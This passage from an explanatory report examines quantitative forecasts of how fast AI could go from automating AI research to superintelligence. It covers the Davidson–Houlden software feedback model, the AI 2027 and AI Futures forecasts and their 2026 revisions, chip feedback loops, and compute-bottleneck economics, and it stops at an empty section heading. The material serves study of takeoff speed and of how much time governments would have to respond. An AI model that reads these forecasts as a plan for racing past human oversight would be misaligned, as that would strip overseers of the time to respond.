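The estimate nearly triples, then falls to slightly below its starting value. Only the first figure and the ratio of 9 to 16 come fairly directly from measurements, and the rest are judgements. If any one of the multipliers were a fifth too high, r would fall below 1, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Davidson and Houlden accept this and use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts nearly 60% of it above 1.

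### The model

The model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and it keeps the number of chips constant from then on. It consists of three equations:

rate of change of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = dS

S is the level of software, R is the research input, L is the thinking that AI puts into research, and C is the compute available for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d only set the starting speed. The Greek letters determine how the speed changes:

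- λ (lambda) is the power that allows for duplicated work, which Davidson set at 0.7 in 2023. The authors use 0.6 and know of no good evidence for it.
- α (alpha) is the relative importance of thinking, as against experiments. They use 0.5.
- β (beta) measures how much harder improvements are to find as software gets better. Their central values imply 0.25.

The third equation completes the feedback loop, since better software produces proportionally more AI thinking. S doubles with any improvement that speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would, so it includes gains from smarter and faster AI as well as from AI that needs less compute to run.

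Putting the second and third equations into the first shows that the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα−β). When software doubles, the time it needs for the next doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(β−λα). Davidson and Houlden rewrite this with two quantities that are easier to estimate, p = λα and r = λα/β:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doubling time shrinks. The value of p, 0.3 in the central case, controls how quickly the doubling time shrinks or grows. It also determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. At 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers overnight would raise the pace of progress by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

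Left alone, the equations still reach infinity whenever r is above 1. Davidson and Houlden prevent this by setting a ceiling on software. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, chosen so that r is zero when software reaches the ceiling:

next r = last r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings to the ceiling)

The paper assumes that r has fallen by half when software is halfway to its ceiling, counted in doublings. This assumption is convenient but has no data behind it. According to the paper, returns might instead collapse long before the ceiling, if further progress needs enormous experiments, or hold up until software is almost there.

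The second equation also assumes that more thinking always raises the research input, even if compute (C) is fixed. A thousand times as much thinking, for example, raises it about 32 times (1,000^0.5). Whether compute bottlenecks would be this mild is disputed. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that the explosion would last beyond about a tenfold gain in algorithms.

### Where the inputs come from

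The initial speed-up is how much faster research becomes at the moment AI takes it over. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking. Five AI researchers who considered this case estimated that it would make AI progress as a whole between 2 and 20 times as fast. The geometric mean of their estimates was 5, which implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the software figure was 28.

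In the model's equations, thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thirty times the speed multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they raise the pace about 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements. A survey of five people is weak evidence, so their caution seems sensible.

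The distance to the ceiling is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden first compare AI with the human brain, assuming that the AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, while a person learning for 30 years uses about 10²⁴. AI training would therefore have to become four orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning, or two to six allowing for uncertainty.

They then guess how far the brain is from the best possible learner. Its largest limitation is a shortage of data. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ moments of experience in 30 years, vastly less than it should have under the rules AI developers use to balance a model's size against its data. Fixing this might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material could add a factor of 3 to 300, freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100, and a fundamentally better learning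 algorithm 3 to 30. They multiply these and some smaller gains to get 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, then cut the upper figure to 10 because they may have counted some gains twice.

The ceiling totals 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Davidson and Houlden treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. For comparison, Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and did not find a much larger gain over any period. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI measured reductions in the compute needed for the same performance, while the ceiling concerns better performance from the same compute.

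### The first few doublings

Davidson and Houlden take it that software, in their broad sense, has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up, the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts

3 months ÷ 8 = 11.4 days.

With p at 0.3 and r at 1.2, the rule for the next one gives

11.4 days × 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 11.4 × 2^(−0.05) = 11.0 days.

The median distance to the ceiling, 11 years of progress, is about 88 doublings of software. So r drops by 0.014, to 1.186, and the third doubling takes 10.7 days and the fourth 10.3. The sixteenth doubling is the fastest, at about 8.5 days. By then r has fallen below 1, so each later doubling takes longer than the one before. Without the ceiling, doubling times would have kept shrinking, and software would have become infinitely good after about eleven months.

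In the median case, most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump. The feedback makes the pace only about a third faster at its peak.

### What the model predicts

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values for the inputs and counted how often it squeezed a given amount of progress into a short period:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
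|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of total AI progress, from chips and software together. Each is assumed to have contributed half of recent progress. In the model, only software keeps improving, so three years of total progress takes as much software improvement as six years used to bring, or 24 doublings at four a year.

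They conclude that progress over one year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast unless AI finds an entirely new way to make progress. By their rough comparison, the model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*.

### From progress to a window

The model predicts how much AI will improve, but not when it will become superintelligent. Estimating when also requires an assumption about how many years of progress, at the recent pace, separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

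Davidson and Houlden equate three years of AI progress with the advance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, or from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and six years with a millionfold increase in effective compute. Using estimates by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that six years of progress could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each AI's lead over the best human researcher would be about three times the best researcher's lead over the median one. That would meet the AI Futures Project's standard for a superintelligent AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden also suggest, very tentatively, that superintelligence in every field might take four more years of progress, for a total of ten.

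The table below applies their rule to each gap, with the median speed-up and ceiling and three different values of r:

| Gap to superintelligence | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 (median) | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress | 4½ years | 7 months | 3 months |
| 6 years of progress | Stalls | 26 months | 3½ months |
| 10 years of progress | Stalls | Stalls | 4½ months |

"Stalls" means the doubling time grows to centuries before software gets there, so more or better chips would have to supply the rest. All the other entries scale with the initial speed-up, and are four times as long if it is 2 instead of 8 and a quarter as long if it is 32. For a three-year gap and the median r, they range from just under two months to nearly two and a half years across these speed-ups.

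If r is high, the size of the gap hardly matters, because AI covers the last seven years of progress in about six weeks. If r is at its median, the size of the gap determines whether software progress alone gives a government a deadline of months, years or none at all. By the same rough conversion, the simulation gives about a 60% chance of a window shorter than a year if superintelligence is three years of progress away, and about 20% if it is ten.

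There is some reason to doubt the right-hand column. At its fastest, that run doubles the level of software about every four hours, but AI developers now take months to train a new system, and some experiments can't be sped up.

The model's timeline also starts when AI has automated AI research, which may happen before AI reaches human level in other fields. If it does, some of the time in the table will have passed before the window opens, so the window will be shorter than the times in the table.

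### Retraining and a gradual start

Training runs that last months could delay the whole process, an obstacle Davidson named in 2023. Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use part of each software improvement to train models faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could finish its runs in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the AI more capable. Companies would also have a strong reason to shorten their runs, since a model that took months to train would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

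Davidson and Houlden included this in a variant of their model. Each time the pace of progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one extra doubling of software. This changes the results by no more than two percentage points. The adjustment slows the acceleration in simulations where r is above 1, but it also slows the deceleration where r is below 1, because training runs can lengthen again as progress slows.

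In the second variant, AI takes over the research gradually rather than all at once, with its contribution growing over five years from a 10% boost to the full speed-up. Since the simulation now starts earlier, when more of the easy ideas remain, the authors raise the median r to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling to 14 years. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year stays at about 60%. The authors describe the results as consistent with their main conclusion, although the chance of at least ten years of progress nearly doubles, from 18% to 32%.

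### How far to trust it

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. They represent AI's ability as a single quantity and don't model how AI would make its discoveries. They assume smooth trends, which excludes both a radical breakthrough and the chance that current methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. They also assume that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years, which could be optimistic if AI has to use a lot of compute to produce its own training data. In public comments on the paper, Davidson agreed with a reader that the treatment of data was one of its biggest weaknesses.

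The model allows no pauses for safety work, legal checks or people trying to understand what the AI has done, and any such pause would lengthen the window. It also leaves out growth in the supply of chips, which would almost certainly continue and would shorten the window. Davidson guessed in the same discussion that this growth might make the slow later stages go two or three times as fast. That would matter most in the middle column of the table, where software takes 26 months to cover a six-year gap.

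The most serious complaint from readers was about the ceiling. One asked why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, when known physical limits barely constrain the answer. He worried that the equations and simulations would make a guess look like a measurement. Davidson agreed that this estimate was "especially ungrounded" and that a much wider range would be fair, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. He defended the model by saying that explicit numbers let other people substitute their own. He also argued that the ceiling matters less if r starts below 1 or soon falls below it, since progress then slows well before software reaches any limit.

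He tested this by raising the upper end of the range for the ceiling by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points. A large error in the ceiling therefore affects the estimate for a long gap much more than the estimate for a short one. A large error in r changes both estimates substantially. For a gap of three years of progress, raising r from 0.7 to 2.5 cuts the estimated time to cross it from four and a half years to three months.

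Another reader doubted that any number of ordinary researchers working side by side could equal one superintelligent researcher. Davidson replied that the model builds up to that comparison in small steps. It starts with the benefit of a slightly better researcher, estimated from people, and assumes that each further improvement of the same size helps as much as the last. That assumption extends evidence about human researchers to minds far outside the human range.

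### Better chips and more chips

AI could also improve the hardware it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two ways this could create a feedback loop. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build and run the factories that make chips. Both give AI more computing power, which makes it better at designing or producing chips.

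| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new AI | About 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make a new stock of chips | About 65% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | 5 more, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

The odds don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. They are based on *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who call it rough and hold it with less confidence. The chip loops look stronger than the software loop because each doubling of inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Robots that can build factories can also build more robots, so doubling the number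 of robots at least doubles how many they can build, provided raw materials don't become too scarce.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip design or chip production, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies have all the data they need about how their own staff do it. Chip design involves more varied tasks and a lot of know-how that experienced engineers pass on in person, and those engineers work at companies that don't build AI. Chip production also needs capable robots, and AI has been slow to improve at robotics.

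The chip technology and chip production loops would add to the software loop, because new software can be designed to suit better chips. If the software loop stalled, they might still lead to superintelligence, but the timing would depend on how fast factories could make chips. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. New chip designs can go into production within weeks, but at recent growth rates, doubling the number of AI chips takes about a year. A window that depends on better or more chips would probably be longer than one that depends on software alone, and the work would involve companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

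## Estimating the window milestone by milestone

Davidson and Houlden's model predicts how fast AI improves, but estimating the window from it also requires a guess about how far superintelligence is beyond human level. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that distance directly. Their takeoff forecast, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, divides the path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence into three gaps and estimates how long AI would take to cross each one. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, replaced that forecast with a larger model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since.

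### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long an AI company's human researchers would need to cross it without help from AI and without more chips. They also estimate the research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. With an uplift of 5, one week of research achieves what would take five weeks without AI. They divide the human-only time by the uplift to get the calendar time.

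| Milestone | Research uplift | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% range) | Simulated time to the next milestone (median) | Median date (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), or a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
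| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The uplift rises within each gap, because AI gets better along the way. Take the 19 years of human work between the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent one. With an uplift of 25 throughout, the work would take nine months, and with 250 it would take four weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the uplift grow exponentially between the two values, so that halfway through the work it stands at 79. The total is then

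(19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10 = 0.30 years,

or about three and a half months. The first half of the work takes nearly three of those months and the second half less than four weeks. The same calculation turns the 95 human years of the last gap into two months.

### How Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the numbers

For the first gap, they considered what the first superhuman coder might lack. Apart from the 15% chance that it lacks nothing, they give a 25% chance that it needs only new training tasks, which people could build in about two years and which would take no more compute. They expect people to need about five years in the remaining 60% of cases, where either the extra training takes more compute and better algorithms have to make up the difference, or teaching an AI to do research is an unsolved scientific problem. It's much harder to check whether research was worth doing than whether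 code passes its tests, which a program can do.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years for the second gap by extrapolation. They assume that when AI matches the company's median researcher, about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace will have gone into it, and that people would need 5 more years to bring it up to the level of the best researcher. This increases the total by a factor of 1.5. The superintelligent researcher is defined as being twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19 years.

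Most of the uncertainty about this gap comes from the 5-year estimate, which has an 80% range of 1 to 25 years. Using 1 year in the formula gives a gap of 2.3 years, and using 25 gives about 390. These two results span nearly the whole range in the table.

The forecast puts the last gap at about 1.5 further steps of the same size. Roughly half a step of that is for going from AI research to every other cognitive task, on the assumption that a system so good at research would need little more to master other fields. Readers who expect law, medicine or engineering to need a lot of separate work will find this half step the weakest number in the forecast.

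The uplifts are also guesses, partly informed by small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the superhuman coder's uplift of 5 by multiplying several smaller gains, such as running experiments at a smaller scale and catching bugs before they ruin a result. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which seemed too high to them. Two other methods gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

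The agreement between those two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The estimate of 24 also starts from what appears to be the same five-person survey that Davidson and Houlden used.

### What the wide range means

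The forecast's median is thirteen months, but its 80% range runs from about three months to more than 73 years, so quoting it as "about a year" leaves out most of that range. The median also assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a fixed supply of compute, and it counts from a point before AI reaches human level.

The forecast assumes a fixed supply of compute, which makes the long end of its range too long. If software progress stalled, the company would in reality buy more chips, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think their upper figure for the last gap is probably too high. More chips would not lengthen the short end. A government that accepted this forecast would have to allow for a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives within three months of the superhuman coder.

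The range is too narrow in one respect, because the simulation varies the human-only times but not the uplifts. For the superhuman AI researcher, the method that gave an uplift of 26 has a 90% range from 8 to 139. If the uplift still grows tenfold, the second gap lasts eleven months with a starting uplift of 8 and less than three weeks with one of 139.

Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates of the first gap, and three of them also estimated the second. Their medians were longer, at about half a year and one year, but they thought a very long second gap was much less likely. They gave a 10% chance that it would last more than about two years, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a 10% chance that it would last more than 56 years.

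The medians in the table also can't be reliably added or subtracted. The three median times add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole path is thirteen, because a single slow gap makes the total long, and any of the three could be slow. The median dates for the superintelligent AI researcher and for superintelligence are five months apart, but the median time between those milestones is two months.

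### Research taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, to matter more than coding once AI can write all the code. Experiments still take time and chips. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that even infinite coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times in the newer forecasting model. Improvements in taste don't hit a limit so early, because an AI that picks experiments twice as informative gets twice as much research out of the same chips.

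Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same answer to an objection based on Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part takes. According to the objection, if a tenth of the researchers' work can't go any faster, research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the rule would hold only if researchers kept doing the same experiments, and that with better taste, researchers could learn more from fewer experiments.

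No one knows how far taste can improve. In the survey of friends, the median answer was that a company staffed with its best researchers would progress about six times as fast as one staffed with its median researchers, and about three times as fast from better taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland see no levelling off near the top of the human range, and they think the best living researcher is unlikely to be at the limit of what is possible. They compare estimating that limit to a caveman walking into the sea and guessing its depth miles from shore.

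They also disagree with Davidson about r, the returns to software research. In April 2025 they calculated that their forecast implied an r of about 4, though the AI Futures Project later put it between 1.6 and 2.8. Davidson estimated 1.2. He starts from how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an older AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this undervalues algorithms that make something new possible. They point out that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but they think that is not enough.

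### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates the growth of effective compute from the past into the future and allows for growth in the company's supply of chips. It no longer uses an estimate of how long humans alone would take to cross each gap.

The simulation has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder. The AI Futures Project estimates when that will arrive by extrapolating the time horizon, a measure from the research nonprofit METR of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In the second stage, AI writes all the code and its research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. The third stage begins when AI no longer needs human researchers, and continues through superintelligence to the limits of what intelligence can achieve. In some simulations, superintelligence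 arrives within months of the start of the third stage. In others, the acceleration stops and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more chips are available.

In the fastest takeoffs, better taste leads to better software, which leads to still better taste. Whether this loop speeds up depends on two numbers. If software becomes ten times as efficient, taste improves by a factor of 10^m, but the total research effort so far has to grow by a factor of 10^β to get there. Taste alone makes progress accelerate if

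m > β.

With Lifland's median settings, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the condition is not met. Each doubling of taste requires 2.4 times as much research as the one before (2^(0.315/0.248)), but AI with twice the taste does research only twice as fast, so each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last.

Lifland is very uncertain about both numbers, and the condition holds in 38% of his simulations. In 17%, the loop speeds up at least as much as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. A takeoff can be fast even when the condition fails, because more chips and better coding add to the progress from taste.

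Most of the change from the older forecast comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The AI Futures Project bases the new estimate on how quickly AI has progressed in other fields from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best people. That is better evidence than a direct guess, but research taste may not follow the same pattern as the skills AI has already mastered.

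### From the automated coder to superintelligence

Lifland reports both what the model predicts with his settings and what he believes after allowing for things it leaves out:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | About 5 years | 2 years |

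Lifland shortens the model's times mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips and automates the wider economy. This work starts slowly, but within three years it could supply the extra computing power that a stalled takeoff needs. He also thinks that companies with vast numbers of AI researchers would switch to research that needs fewer experiments. The two-year median is therefore largely his judgement, and the model alone gives a much slower takeoff.

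Kokotajlo's own median estimate was a year and a half. He trusts the model less on how long takeoff lasts than on when it begins. When the model came out, he did not expect much evidence about takeoff speed within the following year. He also thought that arguments about how to build such a model mattered more than better estimates of its inputs.

Both medians cover periods that start before human-level AI. The interval closest to the window runs from top-expert-dominating AI to superintelligence. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of about 1.25 years from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, and two years from the automated coder to superintelligence. Subtracting one from the other gives an indirect estimate of about nine months for the interval.

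That is probably too long for a median window, because when intervals have a long tail of slow cases, the median for the whole is usually longer than the sum of the medians of its parts. Lifland mentions a similar effect in his own forecasts. His dates for the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI are three years apart, but his median for the interval between them is 1.25 years. Based on his views in early 2026, the median window was probably nine months or less. He was recalling the figures in conversation. He also gave a one in five chance that going from automated coder to superintelligence would take more than about ten years.

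### Revisions in 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted in the scenario. At that pace, the takeoff from coding automation to superintelligence would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than taking up the year 2027 as it does in the scenario. This estimate doesn't account for the slower growth in chips and staff that they expect. By July, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

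The spring revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), mostly changed the estimates of when the takeoff would start. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved their dates for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo also changed some settings, which made his forecast takeoff slightly faster.

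The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), corrected an omission that had made very fast takeoffs look too likely. The model now simulates the training runs that put each better algorithm to use, which makes the takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which makes the takeoff faster.

The three authors had previously been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for government action. They now forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates show how much time a government would have if it had not yet slowed development. An early measure that slowed development would also gain time for later ones.

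Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, worries about delays that no model includes, because real research has many more sequential steps. He therefore sets a minimum of six months between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations. He also caps many of the slow takeoffs, some at two years and others at five or ten, because AI would eventually speed up chip production. Both adjustments apply to the period before human-level AI, so they change the warning time more than the window.

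Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again in November, after METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave an even chance of one arriving before 2029.

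The public can't fully check the evidence behind this change. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's report as proprietary. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the authors have moved in the right direction but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

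An earlier start may also mean a shorter window. In the AI Futures Project's December simulations, the taste loop was about twice as likely to match the strength of the AI 2027 forecast if the superhuman coder arrived in 2027 (35% against 17%). Some of the settings that make the superhuman coder arrive earlier also speed up what follows. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an earlier start means a shorter window. He thinks the takeoff could be extremely fast if the automated coder takes longer to arrive, because companies will have built up far more chips by then.

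### Criticisms and corrections

The best-known criticism of the AI 2027 forecasts, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, concerned the model for when the superhuman coder would arrive. In that model, each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, on the reasoning that AI will one day beat people at tasks of any length. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues had set the strength of this effect by rough judgement, with no range of uncertainty. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, so the model reaches an infinite time horizon within a few years.

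Lifland says that titotal made some good points, which led to changes in the model, and that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found problems earlier. But Lifland rejects titotal's broader argument that forecasts of this kind have little value.

The most serious error he describes concerned diminishing returns. The same research speedup produces less and less progress as improvements get harder to find, but in the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software went on improving twice as fast indefinitely. The model also had a bug in how it estimated AI's contribution before the superhuman coder.

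With Lifland's median settings, the December model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller contribution from AI, and the rest to slower growth in chips and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates of other inputs.

Correcting the error about diminishing returns moved the forecast start of the takeoff but did not lengthen the three gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland had compared people and AI working on the same gap, and their estimate of the human-only time already allowed for the research getting harder.

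In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects to the newer model's complexity. The newer model has 33 parameters, and changing the one that controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can alone move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate that parameter well, and suggests measuring how much AI speeds up the work instead. Lifland and colleagues made a similar change in August, and now give the most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, and less to the time horizon and AI companies' revenue.

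Kwa's own model has eight parameters. It leaves out superhuman research taste and assumes that AI never automates quite all of the research. It still predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032, and in most simulations AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. Kwa concludes that AI would become extremely powerful by the mid-2030s even without superhuman research taste. But he presents the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, and says that a takeoff driven by superhuman taste could be faster than it predicts.

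Nobody has yet tested the assumption about taste that matters most for the window. In August, Lifland estimated that the best researchers at a company have about four times the taste of the median researcher. A superintelligent AI researcher is two further gaps of that size above the best, so it would have 16 times the taste of the best human if the pattern continued. No person at that level exists to compare it with. Lifland and colleagues cite preliminary results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which the AI model Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. If those results hold up, AI may need less time to catch up with the best researchers, but they are little evidence of how quickly it would then pull ahead.

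## Checking the forecasts against measured speed-ups in AI research

Forecasts that superintelligence will follow human-level AI within about a year assume that AI will speed up AI research many times over, and that it can do so even though the supply of computing power can't grow much in that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast, for example, assumes that research goes 5 times as fast once AI is a superhuman coder and 250 times as fast once it is a superintelligent researcher, with the same chips. Economists have studied AI companies' hiring and spending for evidence on the second assumption. Evidence on the first comes from measurements made in 2025 and 2026, many of them by the companies themselves.

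### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

AI research needs thinking, which people or AI can supply, and computing power for experiments. If thinking becomes abundant and computing power does not, how much research speeds up depends on how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits how fast research can go.

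Now suppose an AI company gets a hundred times as much research labour and no more chips. If both inputs start at 1 and carry equal weight, the standard formula is

research input = (½ × compute^k + ½ × labour^k)^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 0.5, k is −1, and the research input comes to 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/100) = 1.98. A hundred times the labour doesn't quite double the research. The same calculation for other values of σ gives very different answers:

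| σ | Research input with 100 times the labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2.58 | 35 | Unlimited |

Davidson and Houlden's model sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, to 1, so a shortage of compute slows research but never stops it. With any lower value and a fixed supply of chips, extra labour can raise the research input only up to a limit. Erdil and Barnett expect the feedback loop to stall early, after about a tenfold gain in algorithms, but that limit can be high. At a σ of 0.8, unlimited labour still makes the research input sixteen times as large.

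Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, meaning that each time the relative price of staff doubled, computing power per employee rose about sixfold. On this evidence, thinking and computing power are good substitutes.

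Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. As the largest AI models grow, experiments may have to grow with them to be useful to researchers. So they counted how many experiments close to full scale a company could run, instead of how much computing power it had. These experiments have become more expensive even though each calculation has become cheaper. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

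The two equations differ over what counts as an experiment. Statistical noise doesn't explain the contradiction between their estimates, since neither margin of error extends to 1. The data are too poor to show which equation is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

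Even the 2024 ratio of experiment to training computing is uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went into experiments and 10% into final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimate of σ, but drift in the ratio over the decade would.

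If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible with a fixed stock of chips, and whether it happens depends on r, the returns to software research. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, growth can become explosive only if discoveries get easier as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

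AI might loosen the compute bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a result at a thousandth of full scale predicts the result at full scale, a company can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. Human researchers already do some of this, so AI would have to do it better to loosen the bottleneck. If AI kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments could grow without any new chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger models.

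Training runs could be a bottleneck too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that better algorithms for the main stage of training improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. If good ideas pay off mainly in bigger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find many improvements they couldn't use. A more hopeful reading is that people found algorithms suited to large runs because their companies kept building larger ones. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would then look for a different kind of algorithm, and we can't tell from past data how many they would find.

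### How much AI speeds up the work today

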